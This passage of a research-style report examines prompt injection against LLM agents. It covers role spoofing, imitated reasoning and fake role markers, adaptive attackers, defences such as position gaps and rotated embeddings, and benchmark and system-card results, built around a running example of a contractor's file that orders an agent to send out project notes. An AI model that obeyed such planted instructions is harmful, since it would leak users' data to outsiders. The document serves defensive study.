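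An attacker can type the characters that spell out a special token, but the software that turns text into tokens splits them into several ordinary tokens. The contractor can therefore write something that looks like a marker to a human reader, but never the marker itself. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that this makes roles easy to tell apart in principle. A model can find the role of any passage by going back to the nearest special token and reading the word after it. A transformer, the kind of network behind LLMs, needs only two layers to do this.

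This is the best case for the assumption, and it is strong. Its weak point is that the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, and nothing in the network forces the model to use them. The model processes each token by drawing on all the earlier ones, and its training determines how much weight it gives the marker compared with the text's wording, subject or position.

In ordinary conversations, all these cues agree. User text carries the user label, sounds like a user, and appears where user text usually does. A model that relied on style alone would get nearly every training example right, so training does little to teach it to rely on the label, the one cue an attacker can't copy.

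### Training a model to rank its instructions

Early chat models learned to follow instructions but not to prioritize them by source. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an explicit ranking of these sources, called the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI later added a developer role between system and user.

The ranking did not hold well in the models of that time. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama models of two sizes, on 100 everyday writing tasks with pairs of contradictory rules, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". One rule went in the system message and the other in the user message, and a program checked which one the reply obeyed. The models followed a single rule 75% to 91% of the time. When the rules conflicted, they obeyed the rule in the system message in only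 10% to 46% of replies on average. Size didn't help much, and GPT-4o scored slightly below GPT-4o mini.

Those numbers look worse than they are because a reply that satisfied neither rule also counted as a failure. The test also doesn't show why a model failed. The model may not have identified which rule came from the system, or it may have identified it and followed the other rule anyway.

OpenAI's more recent training method is much more thorough. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start with a precise version of the ranking. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let *C*ᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, counting down from the system. Then

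*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if any reply is in both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model follows a lower role's instruction if it can do so without breaking a higher one, and otherwise ignores it. If the system message requires a particular data format and the user asks for the word "kiwi", the reply should have both. If the user asks for a different format, the reply should use the system message's format.

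Taken literally, this rule leaves a gap for injections. The contractor's order to send an extra copy of the notes doesn't conflict with anything the user or the developer wrote, so the model can obey all three. To refuse the order, the model needs a further rule to treat tool output as information and never as instructions.

Each training task has three parts: a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a lower-priority message, and a short Python program that grades the reply. A language model drafts the tasks along with sample replies that should pass or fail. Guo and colleagues discard any task whose grader misgrades the samples, then review the rest by hand. They keep the tasks simple so that failures reflect the conflict between instructions, not the difficulty of the task. They use programs as graders because a model in training can learn to fool a model that judges it.

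During training, an attacker model without safety training fills the slot. For a fixed number of tries, it proposes a message, gets feedback on whether the model in training broke the rule, and revises the message. The model in training then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning makes the replies that passed more likely. The attacks get harder as training goes on because the attacker always works against the latest version of the model.

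One shortcut would be to refuse anything that mentions a password. Some of the tasks therefore contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the average score on tests for needless refusal fell from 0.95 to 0.83.

They trained GPT-5-Mini this way. The first six rows of the table show the share of cases in which the model followed the higher-priority instruction or resisted the attack.

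| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Conflicts between system and user | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal set of fixed injections | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks that human attackers failed to break | 64% | 88% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

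The human test is the most informative row. Guo and colleagues hired 127 people, paid bounties for successful attacks, and let them revise their attempts. The attackers made about 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 against the original, and broke fewer tasks, though still 12%. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against the finished version, and it improved steadily throughout its training. So the method makes attacks considerably harder but doesn't prevent them. Most of the tests set users against the system or the developer, and only two were injection benchmarks, so the 94.1% is a poor guide to how the model would handle the contractor's file.

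### Reading the label or recognising the attack

A model may ignore the contractor's order because it identified the file as tool output, or because the order resembles attacks from its training. Both lead to the same behavior on a familiar attack, but only the first protects against wording that nobody anticipated. The second also hurts honest users, because a model that treats every request to upload a file as a possible attack will sometimes refuse its own user.

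Most benchmarks can't distinguish between these explanations, because the hostile text always has the lower-priority role in both training and testing. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between them by moving the same sentence from one role to another. The system prompt described an assistant that must refuse certain requests. An instruction to drop those restrictions appeared either in the user's message, where it has no authority, or in the system prompt, where it does.

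The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% when it came from the system. After Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained it on data based on the 2024 hierarchy proposal, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time. An ordinary security test would record only the refusal rates for user messages and find nothing wrong. But the gap between the two roles had shrunk from 26 percentage points to 0.6, so training had made the model less sensitive to roles. This was a small test of one old model, with 50 prompts and ten replies to each, but it shows that a model can score well on security without telling roles apart.

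To find out what models use in place of the label, they trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples and tested it with attacks, so that memorised attacks could not help. Two shortcuts turned up:

- **The type of task.** The model treated certain kinds of request as instructions wherever they appeared. When Wang, Jiang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its output barely changed.
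- **Closeness to the start.** After they had fixed the first shortcut with swapped training examples, the model gave special authority to whatever came first in the prompt. A few bland opening sentences, of the kind many real system prompts contain, were enough to cut its success on a simple password test from 100% to below 50%.

The extra words, rather than the distance, could have caused the second result. To check, the researchers kept the words the same and changed only the position numbers that mark each token's place. As the key instruction's position numbers moved further from the start, the model gradually stopped treating it as an instruction.

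More training examples reduced this shortcut too, but Wang, Jiang and colleagues expected the model to learn others in its place. Their own fix applies to every token and adds a gap in the position numbers between the system and user messages. If the last system token has position *k*, the first user token gets position *k* + 1 + *d* instead of *k* + 1, with *d* set to 256 or 512. The order within each message stays the same, and the model learns to associate the gap with a change of speaker.

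With the first training set, this raised the share of prompt-stealing attacks resisted from 33% to 62% for Llama and from 70% to 92% for Gemma-2-9b. Performance on ordinary tasks held up. But Llama's resistance to hijacking attacks rose only from 33% to 37%, and it fell slightly on one of the four attack sets. The experiment also used only two roles, each appearing once, so it doesn't show whether gaps would still work in an agent's context, which switches between users, tools and the model itself many times.

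IH-Challenge addresses part of this criticism. It includes harmless examples that resemble attacks, so a model can't get full marks just by reacting to suspicious words. The model trained on it also got better at resisting attacks that impersonate a system message. But the hostile text in its training tasks is always in the lower-priority role, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from reading roles.

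### Role confusion

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how a model distinguishes roles internally. It uses probes, which are small classifiers that predict some property of a token, in this case its role, from the model's internal activity at that token.

Ye and colleagues trained the probe on 250 passages of web text, wrapping each passage in each of five tags: system, user, assistant, tool, and the model's own reasoning. Since the text under each tag was identical, the probe could learn only how the tag itself affects the model's internal activity. Training on real conversations would have taught it very little, because text with a user tag also sounds like a user. For any token, the trained probe gives a probability for each role.

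Ye and colleagues applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reasoning passages scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags and 83% without any tags. When the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, the same passages scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text. Although the probes had learned from tags alone, their scores followed the style of the text even where the tag contradicted it.

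That test covered one conversation and one model. A larger test, with 200 conversations and four open models, more closely resembled the case of the contractor's file. User-written text tagged as tool output scored 76% to 88% as user text and at most 20% as tool output.

Position had a similar effect on the system role. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of a prompt scored close to 100% as system text, while a properly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens into the prompt scored about 5%. This matches the second shortcut that Wang, Jiang and colleagues found using a different method.

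To connect these scores to behaviour, Ye and colleagues tested an attack that placed text imitating a model's own reasoning in a user message or a tool result. They tried it on gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5, all released in 2025 and well behind current models. Each model had complied with at most 4% of the harmful requests in a standard test. With the imitation added, the GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52%, and the other three with more than 80%.

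The strength of the argument seems to have made little difference. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). When another model rewrote the justifications in plain prose without changing their content, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Ye and colleagues then tested ordinary injections by asking an agent to summarise a web page in which they had hidden a command to upload a private file. They kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 different framings, some of which included a label for the supposed speaker. They grouped 1,000 attempts by a score for how strongly the command registered as user text. The agent uploaded the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest. The score still predicted success after they accounted for the labelled speaker, so it captured more than whether the command was explicitly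 labelled as coming from the user.

That curve warrants caution. All 1,000 attempts used gpt-oss-20b, which followed plain injections 26% of the time in an earlier test, against 0% to 2% for the other models. A framing might also make the command more effective in some other way and raise the score as a side effect. The experiment with rewritten justifications is better evidence of cause because it changed the style and kept the argument the same, though the plain version may still have differed in ways nobody measured.

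The probes also help explain the failures that Geng and colleagues recorded. On 160 of their conflicting prompts, the balance between system and user scores predicted which rule gpt-oss-20b would follow, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 when predicting from length. Some of those failures probably began with the model misreading a role, but many must have had another cause.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested two newer open models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, with 2,000 attacks on each. They adapted the role probes to measure how much the injected text resembled system text. The probes distinguished successful attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma, and failed attacks from harmless prompts with 0.63 and 0.76. Role confusion is therefore associated with attack success in these newer models. But measuring how far the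 model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction distinguished successful attacks better, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.89.

They also cite Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 steps in which an agent running on Qwen3-8B had encountered an injection and a probe had detected the exposure. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk and then failed to act defensively. Those failures are hard to explain as confusion about roles, so a better ability to tell roles apart would not obviously have helped.

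### Imitation markers and current models

Ye and colleagues attribute models' confusion between roles mainly to style. Edelman and colleagues tested current models and found that they also use the structure around a message as a cue. Their attacks surround the planted text with imitations of the special tokens that mark roles. A model that simply looked for the last genuine marker would not be affected.

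They measured the two cues, content and imitation markers, separately by asking models whether a snippet had come from a tool. In one version, the snippet's content suggested the wrong role but nothing imitated a marker. In the other, imitation markers surrounded part of some random web text, which gives no hint of the speaker. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong in the first version but failed in the second, while content misled GPT-5.4 more often than imitation markers did. When attacks combined both cues in one set of office tasks, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 carried out planted requests about as often as they carried out the same requests from the user. The attacker in these tests could insert any characters into a tool result, which some products would prevent.

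Edelman and colleagues built a tiny two-layer model to find out why models with so much training against injections still fail to tell roles apart. After ordinary chat training, the model classified roles by content, which made it resistant to imitation markers but vulnerable to misleading content. Further training against misleading content reversed this, because the model switched to using the nearest thing that resembled a role name, genuine or not.

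Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized model, behaved in much the same way. Both kinds of attack completely fooled it before training. Training against either kind worked very well on new attacks of that kind. But training against imitation markers did not help against misleading content. Training against misleading content helped slightly with a few sorts of imitation marker, raising accuracy to 36%, and not at all with imitations of Qwen's own markers. These results strongly support Wang, Jiang and colleagues' worry about patching shortcuts one at a time. Edelman and colleagues accept that developers may train future models against this particular attack, but doubt that this would produce a model that reads the genuine markers.

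They suggest a check outside the model. The software that builds the prompt has access to the true role of every token, so it can compare that role with a probe's reading and raise an alarm when the probe classifies part of a tool result as user text. Their probes, trained on conversations made of random tokens, separated clean prompts from impersonation attacks almost perfectly. Asking the model who wrote each passage also worked until they added an instruction to lie about it. The model's answers then revealed only 25% of the injections on Qwen3.5-27B and almost none on Gemma 4.

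The probes can detect only text that passes for another role. If the contractor's file contains a false claim that an outsider is on the distribution list, the probes can't detect it, because the claim doesn't imitate another role.

### Is the confusion inherent?

David C took the pessimistic side in December 2025, when he called models "inherently confusable". Some processors tag regions of memory by purpose and enforce the tags, much as a database keeps commands apart from values. He sees no equivalent inside an LLM and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for an LLM.

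The prompt does distinguish between roles, through markers that outsiders can't produce, but nothing forces the model to respect the distinction. The disagreement is therefore about whether training or a change of architecture could make a model do so reliably.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that no method working only inside a standard model can guarantee it. The argument begins with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the network. The word "send" has the same embedding whether the user or the contractor wrote it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate for guessing the source from such a representation is

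*P* = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even the best guesser is wrong 5% of the time.

The distributions of the embeddings themselves do overlap. But after a layer or two, a token's representation also reflects the tokens before it, including the genuine markers. Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions still overlap at that stage, which the other side disputes. The two-layer procedure that Edelman and colleagues describe would, in principle, separate them.

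Pant and colleagues prove that no model can guarantee that its decisions, such as whether to call a tool, will stay the same when someone re-encodes the untrusted text without changing its meaning. This property is also a little different from resistance to injections, because a model that obeyed every planted order in every encoding would have it. Their more persuasive point is that text can be re-encoded in endlessly many ways, and a finite amount of training can't certify all of them. This rules out a guarantee but doesn't establish the failure rate, which could be one in ten or one in a billion.

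The proof does not cover three kinds of system: those that process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks with a narrow connection, those that block untrusted text from reaching the parts of the network that make decisions, and those in which a program outside the model authorises each action. The last is close to David C's advice to use ordinary software to limit what a model can do.

Other researchers have tried to make the label harder to overlook. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives each token one embedding when it belongs to an instruction and another when it belongs to data. The data embedding is made by splitting the original embedding's numbers into pairs and rotating each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The contractor's "send" then differs from the user's "send" from the first layer onwards, and no choice of words can undo the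 rotation. The researchers trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters with these embeddings, using ordinary instruction data and no examples of attacks. The table shows the average share of injected prompts on which the attack succeeded.

| Benchmark | Standard model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
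| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 36% |

The rotation seems to be responsible. When Zverev and colleagues gave the injected words ordinary instruction embeddings and changed nothing else, the model followed the injected words almost twice as often. The averages hide large differences between models. Nearly all of the improvement in the last row comes from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, and Llama 2 7B got worse. The tests used fixed attacks and single exchanges, so they don't show how well the method would work in an agent or against an attacker who adapts to it.

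Probes on a Llama model with ASIDE could tell instructions from data with 100% accuracy from the start of processing, yet the attacks in the last two rows still succeeded on that model more than 40% of the time. A model can therefore represent the distinction accurately and still follow instructions in the data. The standard version of the model also separated the two reliably after several layers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by Ye and colleagues that the boundary doesn't exist inside the model. Taken together, the two results more likely mean that the information is there but other cues often outweigh it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* supports this reading by showing that role tags have some influence on behaviour. When it placed the same wrong calculation under different tags, the tag affected whether models pointed out the error.

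An earlier method, ISE, adds a learned vector to each embedding according to its role. Zverev and colleagues found that the resulting separation was also perfect at first but faded in later layers. In their injection tests, ISE gave little or no protection on average.

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Multi-Stream LLMs* and replace the single sequence with a separate stream of tokens for each role. Each stream has its own position numbers, each token carries a learned signature of its stream, and the model reads all the streams in parallel. They report better resistance to injections. But a token in one stream can still draw on earlier tokens in all the others, which the model needs in order to summarise a file at the user's request, so untrusted text can still influence its decisions. Edelman and colleagues note that the work on separate streams, role embeddings and position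 gaps has not included tests with imitation markers.

All of these designs also depend on software outside the model to label text correctly. Zverev and colleagues assume that the system can identify data by where it came from. This works for the retrieval agent, which receives the contractor's file through a file-reading tool. But the mail agent receives the contractor's sentence inside a request from the orchestrator, so the software would label the sentence as an instruction and leave its embeddings unrotated.

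## How often current models still obey injected instructions

Training has not yet produced a model that reliably reads the role markers in its prompt, but a designer may not need one. If the retrieval agent obeyed only one hostile file in a million, premise 2 would be false in principle but still good enough for most offices. Most measurements of how close current models come to that rate are in system cards, the documents in which developers report safety tests on new models.

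### How testers measure resistance

A scenario for testing an agent includes a task, the tools to do it, a place where an attacker's text can appear, and a check for whether the attack succeeded. Each run of a scenario with one attack counts as one attempt.

A test can use a fixed set of attacks, which makes it easy to compare many models but covers only attacks that somebody has already written. It can instead use an adaptive attacker, a person or program that revises the text as the test proceeds. The tester also decides how many attempts the attacker gets and whether to turn on the product's other safeguards, such as a filter on what the model reads. The tester can then report the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. With hundreds of attempts per scenario, attacks on the same model can have a very low success rate by the first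 measure and a very high one by the second.

Test conditions can matter more than the choice of model. VentureBeat reported February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 in which none of 200 injection attempts succeeded in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

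### The Gray Swan benchmark

The best comparison across developers comes from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. Its benchmark builds on a competition described in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) and adds attacks from later rounds. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a graphical interface. In each one, the attacker tries to make the agent do something irreversible, such as steal private data, delete files or make a payment.

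Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, used a version of the benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. By September the benchmark had grown to about 1,800 attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both give results on the larger set. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two sets of restrictions. In the table, "within 15" is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

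| Model | July set, one attempt | July set, within 15 | September set, one attempt | September set, within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | – | 27.0% |

Models have improved. Astra's figure is less than a third of Sol's, and Opus 5's is 2.0%, down from the July figure of 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on, while the Claude models had no safeguards specific to injections during these tests, so this difference does not favor Claude in the comparison.

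The September figure for Fable 5.1 is based on only five successful attacks, which Gray Swan recorded in 7,124 runs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16%.

The source of the attacks is a bigger reason for caution. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models, and Anthropic leaves out models that competitors had attacked directly, because those models tend to do worse on attacks tailored to them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the Claude figures measure how well attacks written for other models work on Claude. Someone attacking a product built on Opus 5 would write attacks for Opus 5. Even refreshing the fixed set of attacks more than doubled Opus 5's figure in two months, although part of that rise may come from a change in the test setup that sent some requests to an older model.

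A developer's own tests can also give different results. OpenAI found that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for Sol. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train the model, so the high score partly reflects training against the same attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests of the older GPT-5.6 family, indirect attacks succeeded in 2.94% of attempts against Luna, 3.32% against Terra and 3.77% against Sol. The order was reversed on Gray Swan's July set, where the success rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A company choosing among the three for an email assistant would pick a different model depending on which test it relied on.

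### What 15 attempts add

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 15 is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵.

For Opus 5 in July, *p* = 0.002 gives 3.0%, but the reported figure was 2.0%. Rounding cannot explain the whole gap, since even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The gap is much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, where 3.1% per attempt would give 38% but the reported figure was 20.0%.

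The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts mostly succeed on scenarios that an earlier attempt had already broken. Suppose that 27 of the 28 scenarios never broke and the last one broke on 5.6% of attempts. The average over all attempts would be 0.2%. Fifteen attempts would have a 58% chance of breaking the weak scenario at least once. Averaged over all 28 scenarios, that is 2.1%, almost exactly the reported figure.

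Other patterns would also fit, but a separate test of Opus 5 found a very similar one. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a graphical interface. With extended thinking on and safeguards off, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. All of these successes came in one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. If the risk had been equal across scenarios, the successes would have been spread over about nine of them.

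The risk to a particular product depends more on whether it resembles one of the weak scenarios than on an average of this kind. In the September benchmark, the chance that an attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts was 4.1% for graphical interfaces, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. The assistant in the running example uses tools, so it falls in the most favourable of these categories, but it would not if it were given control of a browser.

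If attempts within a scenario are independent, the same formula shows that Astra's average rate on single attempts must be at least 0.6% to reach 8.5% within 15 attempts. That is nearly three times the 0.21% in OpenAI's own tests.

### Attackers that adapt

The main evidence against trusting fixed attack sets comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections. In the original evaluations, attack success rates against most of these defences were near zero. Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to each defence, using gradient methods, reinforcement learning, random search and human attackers, and got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Developers have since trained several generations of models against automated attackers, so the 90% figure doesn't indicate how Fable 5.1 or Astra would perform. But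 the experiment did show that a defence with a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed set can offer almost no resistance to an attacker who adapts to it.

Recent system cards support that point with current models. Gray Swan makes an automated attacker called Shade, which improves its injections through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. For the September card, Gray Swan ran two versions of Shade in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The percentages below are shares of attempts, for models using extended thinking. "Detectors" are Anthropic's prompt injection probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

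| Model | Earlier Shade, no detectors | Stronger Shade, no detectors | Stronger Shade, with detectors | Scenarios broken despite detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

The same document reports that Opus 5 obeyed 0.4% of single attacks in the benchmark and 91% of attacks from the stronger Shade. Anthropic reasonably considers the Shade test highly permissive. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked, and a real attacker rarely knows the target's setup so exactly or gets 200 tries without anyone noticing. However, the earlier test was too easy on the models in one respect, because Gray Swan had trained that attacker against older Claude models and ran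 it unchanged on the new ones.

The Fable 5.1 row combines results from two models. Fable has classifiers that block risky requests about cybersecurity, and when one triggers, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happens often in coding scenarios. In the stronger Shade test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, including every one that led to a successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. That is encouraging, but the classifiers determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, so these may have been easier to resist. Users get the combined system, which obeyed more than half the attacks because the cybersecurity classifiers sent requests to a model more vulnerable to prompt injection.

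The newer Fable 5.2 may reduce this problem. In early testing, blocks on cybersecurity requests fell by about 60% compared with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 4.8 should therefore answer fewer requests, though it still answers those that are blocked.

The detectors stop most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed against Opus 5, but few of those that would succeed against Sonnet 5. Dividing the attack success rate with detectors by the rate without them suggests that about 20% of these attacks still get through for Opus 5 and 81% for Sonnet 5. These figures are rough because the rates come from separate runs. If the model and the detectors failed independently, the two percentages should be about equal. The few attacks that fool Sonnet 5 seem to be good at fooling the detectors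 too, so multiplying the two layers' failure rates would be misleading.

Anthropic's strongest configuration, auto mode, adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In browser tests with Fable 5.1, none of 1,100 attempts across 110 scenarios succeeded with auto mode on, compared with 29 without safeguards. Zero in 1,100 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3% for such attacks. But the testers had developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't measure how well auto mode would resist someone who could develop attacks against it directly.

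### More attacks in training, less resistance

An experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology suggests that training a model on more attacks does not necessarily make it more robust. Zorz (2026) reported the experiment in November in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

Researchers ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each set of attacks and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had seen. At its worst, the copy trained on PISmith's larger set obeyed the attacker in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

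A gap of eight tasks could be partly due to chance, and the 40 tasks were ones where simple attacks had already beaten the untrained model. Still, the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups they tried. They attribute this to attack tools reusing any trick that works. Both tools check for variety, but they do so by comparing wording, so changing a few capital letters or adding irrelevant text can be enough to pass. A model trained on the result therefore sees thousands of versions of a few attacks.

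The researchers' alternative, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. After this training, standard attacks in the public test environment AgentDojo succeeded on less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers that rewrote their injections over around 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks. The hardened Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original.

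Variety in attackers' goals may matter as much as variety in their techniques. Most tests measure whether an injection can divert a model to an unrelated goal. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested injections whose goal stays close to the user's own. In their example, a user asks for an announcement of a 10 a.m. workshop, and the attacker wants the announcement to be correct except for the time, which it should give as 11. They allowed three attempts per task and excluded errors that the model also made without an attack. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist injections, attacks with the usual kind of fixed goal succeeded on 3.2% of tasks. The rate was 36.7% when the goal was a slightly wrong answer and 18.4% when it was a harmful addition or change.

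All seven models tested were worse at resisting injections when the attacker's goal was close to the task. The attacks were written by a language model that already had a correct reference answer, which helped the attacker somewhat, but for many office tasks an outsider, such as the contractor in the running example, could guess what a normal answer looks like. An order to send the project notes to a stranger stands out, whereas a summary with one wrong date looks like any other summary and contains nothing that would lead the orchestrator to flag it. Gray Swan's scenarios would not count that failure because they cover only theft, destruction and unauthorised payments.

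### From a rate to a number of incidents

A success rate of 0.2% applies to attacks, so the number of incidents also depends on how many of the items a system reads are attacks:

expected incidents = items read × share that are hostile × success rate per attack.

The table assumes a system that reads a million untrusted items and combines three injection frequencies with three of the rates above. The first row uses the frequency that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web, about eight pages in a million. The frequencies in the other rows are invented to represent an inbox or upload form that attackers have noticed.

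| Hostile items per million | Opus 5 on the July benchmark (0.2%) | GPT-5.6 Sol on the July benchmark (3.1%) | Opus 5 with detectors, stronger Shade (18.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 31 | 182 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 310 | 1,820 |

The number of incidents depends more on the share of hostile items than on the model. At the web's background rate, an assistant built on Opus 5 could read about 60 million pages before the first expected incident. With the same model, a support inbox where one message in a hundred is an attack would have 20 incidents per million messages.

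These are averages, and the actual outcomes would probably be correlated. If an attacker sends one text to 10,000 inboxes served by the same assistant, the attempts are nearly repeats of a single attempt. Most such texts would fail in nearly every inbox, and an occasional one would succeed in a large share of them.

### Nearly solved, or low on average

There are good reasons for optimism. In February, a single attack on Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. In September, an adaptive attacker succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 in tests of the same general kind. Products add further safeguards. Most injections on the public web are crude, and the people who write them have not spent weeks training an attacker against a replica of the target assistant. The best current models already resist these injections well enough that a company would have more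 pressing concerns.

The pessimistic reading rests on the fact that nearly every scenario broke under the stronger Shade, even with detectors on. It applies most to widely sold assistants, because an attacker can buy a subscription, practise on their own account, and send the victim only the version that worked. The success rate that matters is then that of the best text the attacker found, which may be far above the average of everything they tried. The usual reply, that real attackers don't know the target's setup and would give themselves away with repeated attempts, holds much better for a custom system inside one company.

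It is also uncertain how well test results carry over to ordinary work. Help Net Security reported that both versions of the newest Claude model, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, produced outputs expressing suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic is less confident in predicting their behaviour outside tests as a result. It is not known whether this suspicion makes them less likely to obey injected instructions.

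The pessimists have the better argument about premise 2 as a security assumption, because security has to hold against people who choose their attacks. The optimists are right that the premise now holds against most attacks that occur. A contractor who pastes an instruction copied from the internet into the project file will almost certainly fail against the best models. But a contractor who knows which assistant the company uses and has a few weeks to practise on it has a fair chance of getting the retrieval agent to obey. The project notes would then be safe only if the retrieval agent's lack of a mail tool protects them.

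## The third assumption: a split prompt context cannot be attacked

If the retrieval agent follows the contractor's instruction, the safety argument depends on premise 3, that the split context keeps the instruction from reaching the mail tool.

Designers use the term "split context" for several arrangements that differ greatly in strength. The weakest puts labels around untrusted text inside a single prompt. Another relies on untrusted text arriving in separate items, so that software can check each one before the model reads it. The strongest sends trusted and untrusted text to separate model calls, and ordinary software carries values between them. Only separate calls can guarantee anything about what the system will do, and even they do not guarantee that it cannot be attacked.

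### Labels within one prompt

Chat templates already mark roles, and developers can add labels of their own, such as a tag that names each document's source. The prompt partitioning that researchers proposed after EchoLeak also works this way if all the partitions go to the same model. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three such techniques at Microsoft:

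- Delimiting puts chosen symbols before and after the document.
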